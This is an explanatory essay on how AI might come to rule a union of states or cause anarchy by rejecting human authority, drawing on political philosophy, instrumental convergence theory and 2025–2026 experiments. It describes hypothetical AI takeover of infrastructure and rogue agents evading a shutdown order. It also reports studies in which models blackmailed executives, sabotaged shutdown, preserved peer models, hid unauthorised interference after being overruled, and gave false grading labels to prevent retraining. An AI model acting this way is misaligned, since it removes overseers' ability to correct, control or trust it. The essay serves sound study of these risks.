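# AI and world government: how AI might rule a union of states or cause anarchy by rejecting human authority

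## What does it mean for AI to rule the world, or to refuse human rule?

The study of AI and world government concerns two hypothetical futures. In the first, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests come to control the institutions that govern the world. In the second, AI systems stop obeying human authorities without replacing them, so nobody can enforce common rules. Most writers on the subject have in mind systems that companies might build in the coming years or decades. Their work draws on political philosophy, international relations theory and AI safety research, fields that sometimes use the same terms differently.

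In a hypothetical example of the first future, forty states form a league to manage a shared electricity grid, grain reserves and arms inspections. No member trusts the others to run these, so they give the work to an AI system that all of them have examined. For ten years it does the job well. Its developers meant it to keep the power supply stable, but training produced a system that protects its own computing centres first. In a dry year it cuts the power to irrigation pumps in six countries to keep those centres running. The governments vote to replace it, but they cannot enforce the decision because the system now controls the grid, the inspectors' drones and the accounts used to pay the league's staff.

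The second future could start when a judge orders a company to shut down a group of AI agents that trade freight contracts. The company complies, but copies of the agents keep running on servers abroad and pay the rent out of their trading income. Agents in ports and banks begin to ignore orders too. Within a year, judges in a dozen countries are issuing rulings against software that no police force can find. No machine claims to govern anybody. Laws on contracts, tax and safety still exist, but anyone who wants to break them can do it through an agent.

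An AI agent, as used here, is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps to pursue a goal with little human direction. The system that runs the grid is a misaligned AI, meaning its goals differ from what its developers or the public intended. Its values are also antagonistic, meaning that pursuing them deprives humans of something they need, whether or not the system bears anyone ill will. The freight traders are rogue AI because they keep acting outside the control of any person or institution responsible for them. Much of the literature assumes superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and persuasion, but neither story strictly requires it.

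### Power, authority and unions of states

Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind a population and to have them carried out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* follows the philosopher R. P. Wolff in defining authority as "the right to command and correlatively the right to be obeyed". Sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory. Kings, juntas, communist parties and peoples under constitutions have all held it. By this definition, the holder need not be human but must have a source of legitimacy that the parties acknowledge, such as a body of law. The league's AI lost its borrowed authority after the vote and kept only its power.

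Sovereignty can also be limited to certain matters. Members of the European Union, for example, are sovereign over defence but not over trade policy. An AI could likewise have final authority over only electricity, so "ruling the world" need not mean ruling the whole world or every part of life.

The league in the story is a confederacy, a union whose members keep their sovereignty and delegate limited powers to a common body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), members of a confederation can typically leave and can veto many decisions. The common body has no tax base or electorate of its own, and its decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly. Switzerland before 1848 and the North American states between 1776 and 1787 are examples. In a federation, a constitution divides power between the members and a common government. Neither side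 can change that division alone, and the common government deals with citizens directly.

World government ordinarily means uniting all humankind under one political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who describes a world state as a "global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence".

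In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced a wider category, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone has an interest in following and enforcing.

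A confederacy under AI control does not meet this definition, because the centre cannot prevent threats to its supremacy as long as members can leave or refuse. The league's AI comes close to being a singleton only once the vote fails, and only if the forty states are the whole world or can dominate the rest of it.

### Anarchy and disorder

International relations theorists use "anarchy" to mean only the absence of an authority able to enforce common rules. That absence need not be violent, although the word suggests riots in everyday speech. "Disorder" is the better word for the violence and breakdown of services that may follow.

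In the technical sense, the world is already in anarchy. Each state claims external sovereignty, the right to govern without outside interference. If every state has that right, no authority stands above them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls anarchy the basic condition of international relations. The United Nations does not change this, because its Charter forbids attacks on a state's independence and territory but also sharply restricts intervention in a state's affairs, and the organisation depends on its members to supply any force. Some scholars object that powerful states impose hierarchies on weaker ones. They do, but there is still no common enforcer.

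Scholars disagree about how much harm anarchy causes. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) cites a list of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people, nearly 30 million in all. The list includes civil wars and insurgencies, so the lack of a world authority cannot explain all of these conflicts. Hedley Bull and other theorists of "international society" argue that states without a ruler still follow shared norms. Without such norms, it would be hard to explain the world order, meaning the states, treaties, institutions and habits through which humans now settle international affairs.

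Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for tolerating anarchy between states. He thought life without a government was miserable for individuals, but he saw much less need for a government over governments, because states protect their subjects' work and livelihood even while they threaten one another. This applies directly to the story of the freight traders. AI systems that ignored treaties would add little to the anarchy that already exists between states, but systems that ignored courts would bring anarchy inside states, where Hobbes's argument depends on order.

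Either future can also lead to the other. Immanuel Kant warned that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally lapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. An AI that could attend to every district at once might avoid this problem, though no one has shown that it would. Disorder, in turn, could make people more willing to accept a ruler, whether human or AI. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

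### Four outcomes that people confuse

People use "AI takeover" for outcomes that would leave them in very different positions. Asking who could still reverse a decision helps tell these outcomes apart.

*An AI governs* when its decisions bind a human population and no human can overrule them, whether the population lives well or badly. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving the rest alone. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. A badly run state today loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, or its neighbours intervene, but a singleton would have no competitors or neighbours.

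*People govern by means of AI* when a leader, party or company uses AI systems to dominate everyone else. The machines may do all the surveillance and policing, but a human can still order them to stop. This category includes seizures of power with AI's help, which would be a political catastrophe even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

*Humans survive without influence* when economies, cultures and states no longer need human participation and so stop responding to human wishes. Researchers call the slow form of this process gradual disempowerment. It may happen without a seizure of power, and perhaps without an identifiable ruler. *Instrumental succession* describes a more hopeful outcome, in which a gradual transfer of agency to AI could bring humans and AI into closer collaboration, provided that humans understand the process early and steer it.

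The remaining case is *Humans die out*, where "rule" is the wrong word because nobody would be left to govern. An AI would not have to be hostile to cause this. *Extinction of the human species* describes how a highly capable but misaligned system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the Earth's environment on a large scale, and people would die because the system was indifferent to their survival.

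Policy analysts have begun to distinguish between these possibilities. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists separate risks for the displacement of humans from decision-making, tyranny by a single actor who controls AI, and loss of control to a rogue superintelligence. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, likewise argues that people who worry about AI takeover should also take seriously extreme concentration of power and the systemic disempowerment of humanity.

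Definitions of catastrophe differ just as much. Bales defines it broadly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. A harsh but stable AI government that kept cities running would be a catastrophe under Bales's definition but might not be under Turchin and Denkenberger's. Estimates of "the risk from AI" that use different definitions are therefore not comparable.

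### War with a superintelligence and war by one

Draper distinguishes two kinds of war involving artificial superintelligence (ASI). In an ASI-enabled war, a government uses the system to pursue its own aim. The case that most concerns Draper is a government seeking global domination. In an ASI-directed war, the system's safeguards have failed and it seeks domination for itself. It might begin with cyberattacks, rigged elections or coups, any of which would give a state cause for war if the state found out.

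Draper's main worry is that a war enabled by a superintelligence could become a war directed by one. Militaries have the money and the motive to build a superintelligence first, so the first one may well be designed to defeat rivals. In Draper's scenario, politicians then rewrite its goals to serve a national cause, perhaps in haste and against the advice of its programmers, which leaves the goals incoherent and the safeguards weak. The system helps its state to win, but afterward no one can approve or forbid what it does, and it turns on its owner. Draper hesitates to call this rebellion, because that is a human concept, and instead describes it as a collapse of safeguards.

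Every step in that argument is conjecture. Draper offers no experiment in which political tampering made an AI system hostile, and the account of how a superintelligence would reason follows earlier theoretical work, much of it by Turchin and Denkenberger. They make the worthwhile point that if AI improves gradually, the first system to fight may be only slightly more capable than people and poor at predicting the results of its own actions. Casualties could then be very high even if the system tried to limit them.

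The distinction between enabled and directed war is useful even to someone who rejects the chain. If a state wins an enabled war, people still govern, by means of AI, whereas if a superintelligence wins a directed war, it governs, unless no people survive. The remedies also differ, because a peace treaty gives governments reasons not to start an enabled war, but it is far less clear that it would restrain a system that never signed it, though Draper hopes it might. Neither kind of war is certain, since the two sides may have a bargaining range, a set of settlements that both prefer to fighting.

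### History of the idea

Much of the argument about AI rulers repeats an older debate about whether a single ruler should stand above all states, with AI in place of the monarch. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a universal monarch could judge fairly between kings because he would already possess everything and so want nothing more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, held that a world government would pursue its own interests at the expense of states, just as domestic governments do.

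Machine revolt and machine rule appeared first in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against their makers. A 1950 story by Isaac Asimov is closer to the present subject. Earth has a human World Co-ordinator and four regions, and a supercomputer manages each region's economy. The machines appear to be making mistakes, but they are quietly moving their human opponents out of positions of influence, for humanity's own good. By 1997 the engineer Kevin Warwick was arguing in earnest, in a popular book, that machines more intelligent than humans would almost inevitably take over.

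Bostrom shifted the discussion from robots to political structure. In a note on singletons, based on remarks published in 2002, Bostrom treated a superintelligent machine as one of several possible holders of supreme power, and weighed the gains, such as an end to arms races, against the risk of a bad singleton that might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, chiefly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. This extrapolates from a trend and does not show that the last step will follow. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how a machine might reach that position by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps after taking over infrastructure and military robots.

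Four years later Turchin and Denkenberger tried to map the whole field. They sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster: human error or malice, the AI itself, a poor relationship between the two, or many actors together. Their scale runs from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to a mature AI that has taken over the Earth. The routes they give to that last stage include an alliance with a large state and a revolt against the AI's creators. The scheme helps in deciding whom a precaution should target, but they left estimating the likelihood of each scenario to future work.

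By 2025 the idea had reached defence policy. Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, discussed it in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre said that artificial general intelligence, AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks, might gain enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". The testimony also covered more familiar worries, such as sudden superweapons and instability from an arms race. Mitre called the arrival of such AI plausible but stressed that its timing was very uncertain. RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", which simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials who must recommend a response.

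### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents already exist. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a RAND paper from July, describes them as AI tools that can act on their own and might assist or even replace human actors. Agents now write and run software through long chains of steps, alone or in teams, and they have quickly become better at breaking into other people's computers. In February 2025 Bales could still call the cyber abilities of language models rudimentary, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control over software, but it was not political power, because an agent that breaks into a server has not yet made a decision that binds anyone.

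## Why might an AI come to oppose human government?

An AI agent that can break into a server still needs a reason to turn that ability against a government. The standard explanation does not require hatred or a love of power. It begins with ordinary goals:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee humane goals.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with resources, continued operation and freedom from interference.
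4. Human governments can seize resources, order shutdowns and interfere in other ways.
5. A capable AI therefore has a reason to weaken or capture human government.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out much of this argument in 2008, borrowing from microeconomics, and Bostrom later wrote its best-known version. An AI with a reason to oppose human government might still not do so, and much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether it would.

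### Will AI systems have goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists goal-oriented behaviour among the reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more cautious. A highly capable system may not have to be an agent, but companies will probably build agents because they can replace human labour. Agents are already in use, so the premise that companies will build them is no longer very speculative.

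An AI can work through an assigned task without having a stable goal for the world. Formal versions of the argument usually model an AI as an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the best average score. Tarsney adopts this assumption but doubts the common argument that optimisation will eventually turn any agent into a maximiser. An assigned task may be enough to cause a brief conflict. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, repeats Omohundro's example of a chess program, which has a reason to stop anyone switching it off in mid-game. That reason disappears when the game ends, whereas a lasting campaign against a government would need a goal that continues after the task ends.

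### Does intelligence bring humane goals?

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The usual example is a highly intelligent system whose final goal is to make paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that "more or less" makes the thesis a claim about what people should usually expect to be possible. The paper distinguishes a strong version, which covers every environment, from a weak one, under which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples work only against the strong version. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions one situation in which an agent might want to change its own goals. Other agents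 may base their behaviour on those goals, so it could make itself always honour contracts.

The thesis has roots in David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot supply them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts this with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer's hope that the ability to reason might lead to moral insight. If they are right, a superintelligence could turn out kinder than its developers made it, but the same insight might lead it to conclude that some governments have no right to its obedience.

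The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the paperclip story relies on two kinds of intelligence, because the AI is general enough to outwit humanity but never asks whether paperclips are worth making. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a system unable to reflect on its goals would not be superintelligent. But an agent can examine a goal and keep it, and the story still works if the AI does this.

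*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on biological grounds and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence always comes with values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Even if this is true, the values need not be humane, since predators evolved too. An AI that learned its values from human writing could learn political ambition along with kindness.

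Orthogonality is therefore defensible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting what companies will build. To predict that, writers look at how training goes wrong. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want, or a system may learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples of both. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

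Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones, because the systems that made them were very simple and language models understand morality fairly well. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

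*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. The training worked for chat but did not carry over well to agents that used tools. A decent answer in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with access to a company's systems.

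### Does power serve most goals?

The instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. Omohundro named four: becoming more efficient, protecting one's goals from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nobody has to program these in, because each helps an agent achieve almost any other goal.

Suppose an AI can bring about any of nine outcomes if it stays on, and that switching it off leads to a tenth. An observer who knows nothing about the AI's goals might treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite, which gives a nine in ten chance that staying on is the better choice for the AI. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems for agents that maximise a reward, showing that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

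Tarsney generalises the idea further, to an agent whose scores for outcomes are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any set of scores. An instrumental goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it, and power meets this definition. Tarsney also proves that many options cannot be ranked by power until one knows what the agent wants. Control of a port and control of a bank, for example, are useful for different things, so the theory does not predict which an AI would choose.

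The prediction that an AI will seek power becomes firmer as the AI approaches absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that can secure any outcome will do at least as well as it would in any other position. Instrumental convergence therefore does little to predict the behavior of an AI competing for ordinary influence, but is more useful for predicting that of an AI with a real chance of becoming a singleton.

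Thorstad accepts that power is useful but distinguishes three claims that others conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the fear of an AI takeover, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

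This is the best objection to the whole argument, partly because someone can raise it while accepting nearly everything else. But Thorstad already has those scruples, while developers have to train them into an AI. The dispute then depends on how well training works. Theorems about random goals cannot settle that, because developers do not pick goals at random.

### Government as an obstacle

Governments can interfere with an AI by taxing its owner, confiscating its computers or ordering a company to retrain it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override, the power to stop or reverse what an AI does, as an obstacle to almost any goal. The paper derives this from premises about the system's persistence, without assuming which goals are common. This is its answer to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that random desires produce only a bias toward certain choices. But the paper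 concedes that knowing the direction of an AI's incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the AI will do.

Whether an AI opposed human government would depend heavily on how much government hindered it. Governments also maintain power grids, enforce contracts and keep the peace, and an AI would need most of those things. Companies dislike many regulations, yet they usually comply, lobby or move abroad and seldom try to overthrow the state. An AI in a similar position might prefer to take control of a ministry rather than destroy it, or might tolerate the ministry if resistance looked too difficult or risky.

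Three motives could lead an AI to oppose a government, and they call for different responses:

- *Indifference*: the AI pursues something else and people get in the way. The league's grid system had nothing against farmers when it cut off their pumps. Changing its goals, or limiting what it can reach, would solve the problem.
- *Rivalry*: the AI and the government want the same resources, or each fears what the other could do. A rival may accept a bargain if it gains more from the deal than from a fight.
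- *Principled rejection*: the AI acts on a judgement that an order is wrong, or that the people giving it have no right to command. Offering it more computers would miss the point, but withdrawing the order might not.

Most of the theoretical literature concerns indifference and rivalry. Some of the most interesting laboratory results of 2026 concern principled rejection.

### Military power as a convergent goal

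Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that most ambitious goals encourage an AI to seek military power. If an AI's goal has no limit in space or time, or covers the whole surface of the Earth, it will conflict with everyone else's plans. The AI's likely opponents are first its own developers, who can switch it off, and then nation states, other teams that might build a competitor, and any competing AI that already exists. To prevail, it needs weapons or at least a stronger bargaining position.

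They define militarisation broadly, as creating the means to kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", together with a strategy for global domination. Wiping a rival laboratory's hard drives would count, so an AI would not need tanks.

The outcome depends largely on how far ahead the first system is. With an overwhelming lead, it might win without visible violence. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams reached the goal at random moments during one year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. They admit that the true gap could be much longer because most existing teams work on narrow AI. Bostrom expects the leader to pull away, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given reasons to think the gap would shrink, in which case several AIs of similar strength could face one another.

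Even an AI devoted to human welfare would face pressure to oppose human government, because it would have to reach everybody on Earth to protect them from other AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to Christianity and communism, whose followers built military empires in the name of love and of better lives for workers, respectively.

The argument holds mainly for AIs with unlimited goals. A system that only has to run a power grid has no need to conquer anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger respond that an AI without the aim of world domination would probably have little effect on global events and could be ignored. That seems wrong, since the league's AI harmed six countries without any such aim. They also quote Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who predict that rational agents will trade and cooperate as long as this yields more than force. If so, whether a self-improving AI seeks military power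 would depend on how strong the other side is.

### When politicians change an AI's goals

In Draper's scenario, politicians rewrite a superintelligence's goals to serve a national cause, so the conflict can arise without an accident in training. The system need not have begun as a military project, because a government could confiscate, steal or repurpose one that others built for peaceful use.

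Competition makes the change tempting. Draper cites Bostrom's review of six technology races in the twentieth century, in which the runner-up trailed the leader by about one to sixty months. A government that expected to lose its lead within weeks would have little patience for safety checks.

If an AI is ordered to secure one country's supremacy, every other country will see it as opposed to human government from the start, even if it obeys its own leaders perfectly. It would turn on those leaders only if something else went wrong. For instance, they might try to call off the campaign, and the AI might treat them as another obstacle to the goal they gave it.

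The plan could also fail earlier. If capable agents tend to protect their goals from change, a superintelligence might resist the politicians' edits to its goals. People would probably welcome this resistance if the edits were monstrous, but the AI would still have overruled a government about the AI's purpose.

### Tests of self-preservation

To count as lasting, a political aim would have to appear in unrelated tasks, persist when the model's role or name changed, and guide its behaviour when nobody had mentioned the aim. Most experiments test only whether a model resists a particular instruction in a situation that researchers designed to provoke resistance. They can show that a model is able to deceive or coerce the people in charge, and how often it does so under those conditions, but not that it carries a plan from one conversation to the next.

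The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025. As Chin describes it, the researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair. When the researchers removed the less harmful options, most models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or something similar. Explicit instructions not to do so made this behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. The researchers had seen no such behavior in actual use.

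Palisade Research, a non-profit group, tested whether models would resist being shut down the same year. It gave them mathematics problems and warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. In October 2025 Palisade made the instruction stronger and clearer, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time.

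Critics argued that o3 was simply facing conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. The fall from 79 to 7 supports this explanation, but Grok 4's behaviour under the stronger wording is harder to explain that way. Palisade suggested that models may instead learn to get around obstacles from training that mostly rewards correct answers. Shutdown resistance would then be a by-product of persistence rather than of a wish to survive.

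*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without giving them conflicting orders. Each model judged the same software upgrade twice, once in the role of the installed system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model chose to keep the installed system when playing that role but recommended the replacement when playing the other. A consistent judge would score zero. Most models scored above 40 percent, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 percent. A version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning scored 77.7 percent. The bias was worst when the replacement was only slightly better. Reasoning reduced the bias. For example, one Qwen model scored 76.6 percent in its ordinary version and 33.2 percent in the version that reasons first.

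Still, a model that defends whichever role the researchers give it is preserving a "self" that exists only in the prompt.

Models also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports on eight models that were told only about their past dealings with another model. All eight acted to save that model from shutdown in some runs, at rates of up to 99 percent, although nobody had asked them to. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes or pretended to comply. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that companies increasingly use one agent to supervise another, and that the supervisor may give a false report to protect the agent it supervises. A government that used AI inspectors to check AI administrators would have the same problem.

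### Do models hold political values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences. They had 23 language models choose repeatedly between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the chance that a model picks x over y as

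P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the formula predicts choices well, the model is choosing as if it had one consistent ranking. The fit improved as models grew. Among the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

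The researchers also tested the models' preferences on 150 proposals for US policy. These preferences clustered closely together, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. Larger models' answers showed more opposition to future changes in their own values, which fits the prediction that agents protect their goals. Their answers also showed more opposition to coercive power, which counts against a general drive toward military force. Mazeika and colleagues stress that a stated preference against changed values does not mean that present models resist such changes.

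Two studies from June 2026 make these values look less solid. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often as it becomes more attractive. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 percent of cases without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent, so coherence did not simply grow with size. The standard is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. The retest also left out the questions about legal rights for AIs.

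Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes a political policy, if their entry won. The models' choices between outcomes were highly consistent, but blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work they produced after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

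Models seem to have political leanings that show up when someone asks, but there is little sign that they work to advance those leanings. Zhou and Ackerman did find that one kind of outcome affected the models' work, which got worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. That work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

### How newer models behave

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on the original evaluation.

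Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on examples of an AI turning down similar temptations cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. If fiction can change behaviour that much, the 2025 result is better evidence of gaps in training than of a hidden ambition.

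A score of zero can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test and scored close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

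Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in models from six companies. One scenario was set in a fictional AI laboratory, where managers had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but many openly blocked or altered the work, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Gemini also wrote in 12 runs that the situation might be a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates cannot be used to rank the models or estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

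The researchers' most political result came from a grading task. Models had to label records in which a Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4 percent of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it did so in 3.3 percent. Even with an explicit option to decline, it gave the false label in 16.7 percent of calls. With the original prompt, the four models from other companies gave the false label in 1.1 to 14.4 percent of calls, although the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

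This is the closest any of these experiments comes to principled rejection of human authority. The false labels served a purpose beyond the task because they protected how future models would treat a surveillance order. They do not amount to a wish to govern, and many people would share the objection to mass surveillance. But the result also suggests how Draper's politicians might fail. A government that used AI to help retrain other AIs for a national cause could receive false reports from a system that disapproved of the cause. If the system refused openly, officials could still argue, change the order or use another system, but false labels take the decision away from them without their knowledge.

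## How could an AI come to dominate a union of states?

A union of states that discovers false reports is slower than a single government to replace whoever wrote them, because its members must first agree. An ambitious outsider can exploit the delay. Kings and overly powerful member states have captured or broken up confederacies in the past, and their methods are a fair guide to the opportunities an AI would have.

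### How confederacies fail

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, to persuade New York to adopt the US Constitution in place of the Articles of Confederation, which had left thirteen states sovereign. Several essays from December 1787 argue that the design of unions of sovereign states makes them unstable.

In *The Federalist 15*, Publius argues that the basic mistake is to make laws for governments instead of individual people. A law needs a penalty. Courts can punish a person, but only an army can punish a state, so the decrees of the American Congress, though laws in theory, were in practice recommendations. Some states paid less than their share. The others asked why they should carry more of the burden, and one after another they withdrew their support.

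In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton describes two ways such a union can die. In a violent death, the union tries to coerce a disobedient member, the member finds allies among its neighbours or abroad, and the war dissolves the union. In a natural death, obedient members start copying disobedient ones. Hamilton thought an army large enough to make the members obey would bring military despotism, and that the union could never afford such an army anyway.

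The Greek cities of the Amphictyonic Council had equal votes, and the council had the formal power to fine a member or turn the whole union's force against it. In practice, as Madison and Hamilton recount in *The Federalist 18*, Athens dominated Greece for 73 years, Sparta for the next 29, and Thebes later. Deputies from the strongest cities intimidated and bribed those from the weaker ones. The German Empire had an emperor, a legislature and two supreme courts, but *The Federalist 19* calls it a "nerveless body" whose princes fought the emperor and one another. In the United Netherlands, important decisions required all seven provinces to agree. *The Federalist 20* explains that the rich province of Holland often paid first and recovered the money from the others afterwards, more than once at bayonet point.

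These essays are campaign literature, and Publius chose cases that suited the argument. The Tenth Amendment Center, an American group that defends the powers of the states, calls the Dutch example rhetorical and points out that the Dutch economy thrived with little central regulation. The Dutch republic also lasted about two centuries and the German Empire far longer, so a weak centre does not quickly destroy a union. Both finally fell under French military pressure, roughly as Publius would have predicted.

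An AI would gain little by capturing the centre of a confederacy if the centre is usually the weakest part. *The Federalist 18* concludes that federal bodies tend more toward anarchy among the members than tyranny at the centre. *The Federalist 17*, as the University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* summarises it, likewise expects the states to encroach on the general government, because people know their state governments better and depend on them for justice and protection. But the old centres were weak partly because they had few staff and had to ask the members to do nearly everything. AI agents could inspect, collect and pay in every member state at once, which would make the centre worth capturing.

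### Is a world union likely?

Kant hoped that a loose union could keep the peace. His *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) bases the law of nations on a "federation of free states", each with a republican constitution. The members would promise not to attack one another, but no common power would force them to keep the promise. Kant accepted that a world republic, whose laws would bind states as civil laws bind citizens, was the rational goal, but he doubted that states would agree to one. Scholars still dispute whether he saw the federation as the final goal or as a step toward a union that could coerce its members.

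An AI that took control of a world republic would gain an army, a treasury and a police force. Kant's federation has none of these, so an AI that controlled its council would gain no means of enforcing decisions. But the federation depends on each member choosing to comply, and an AI that advised the members could influence that choice without controlling the council.

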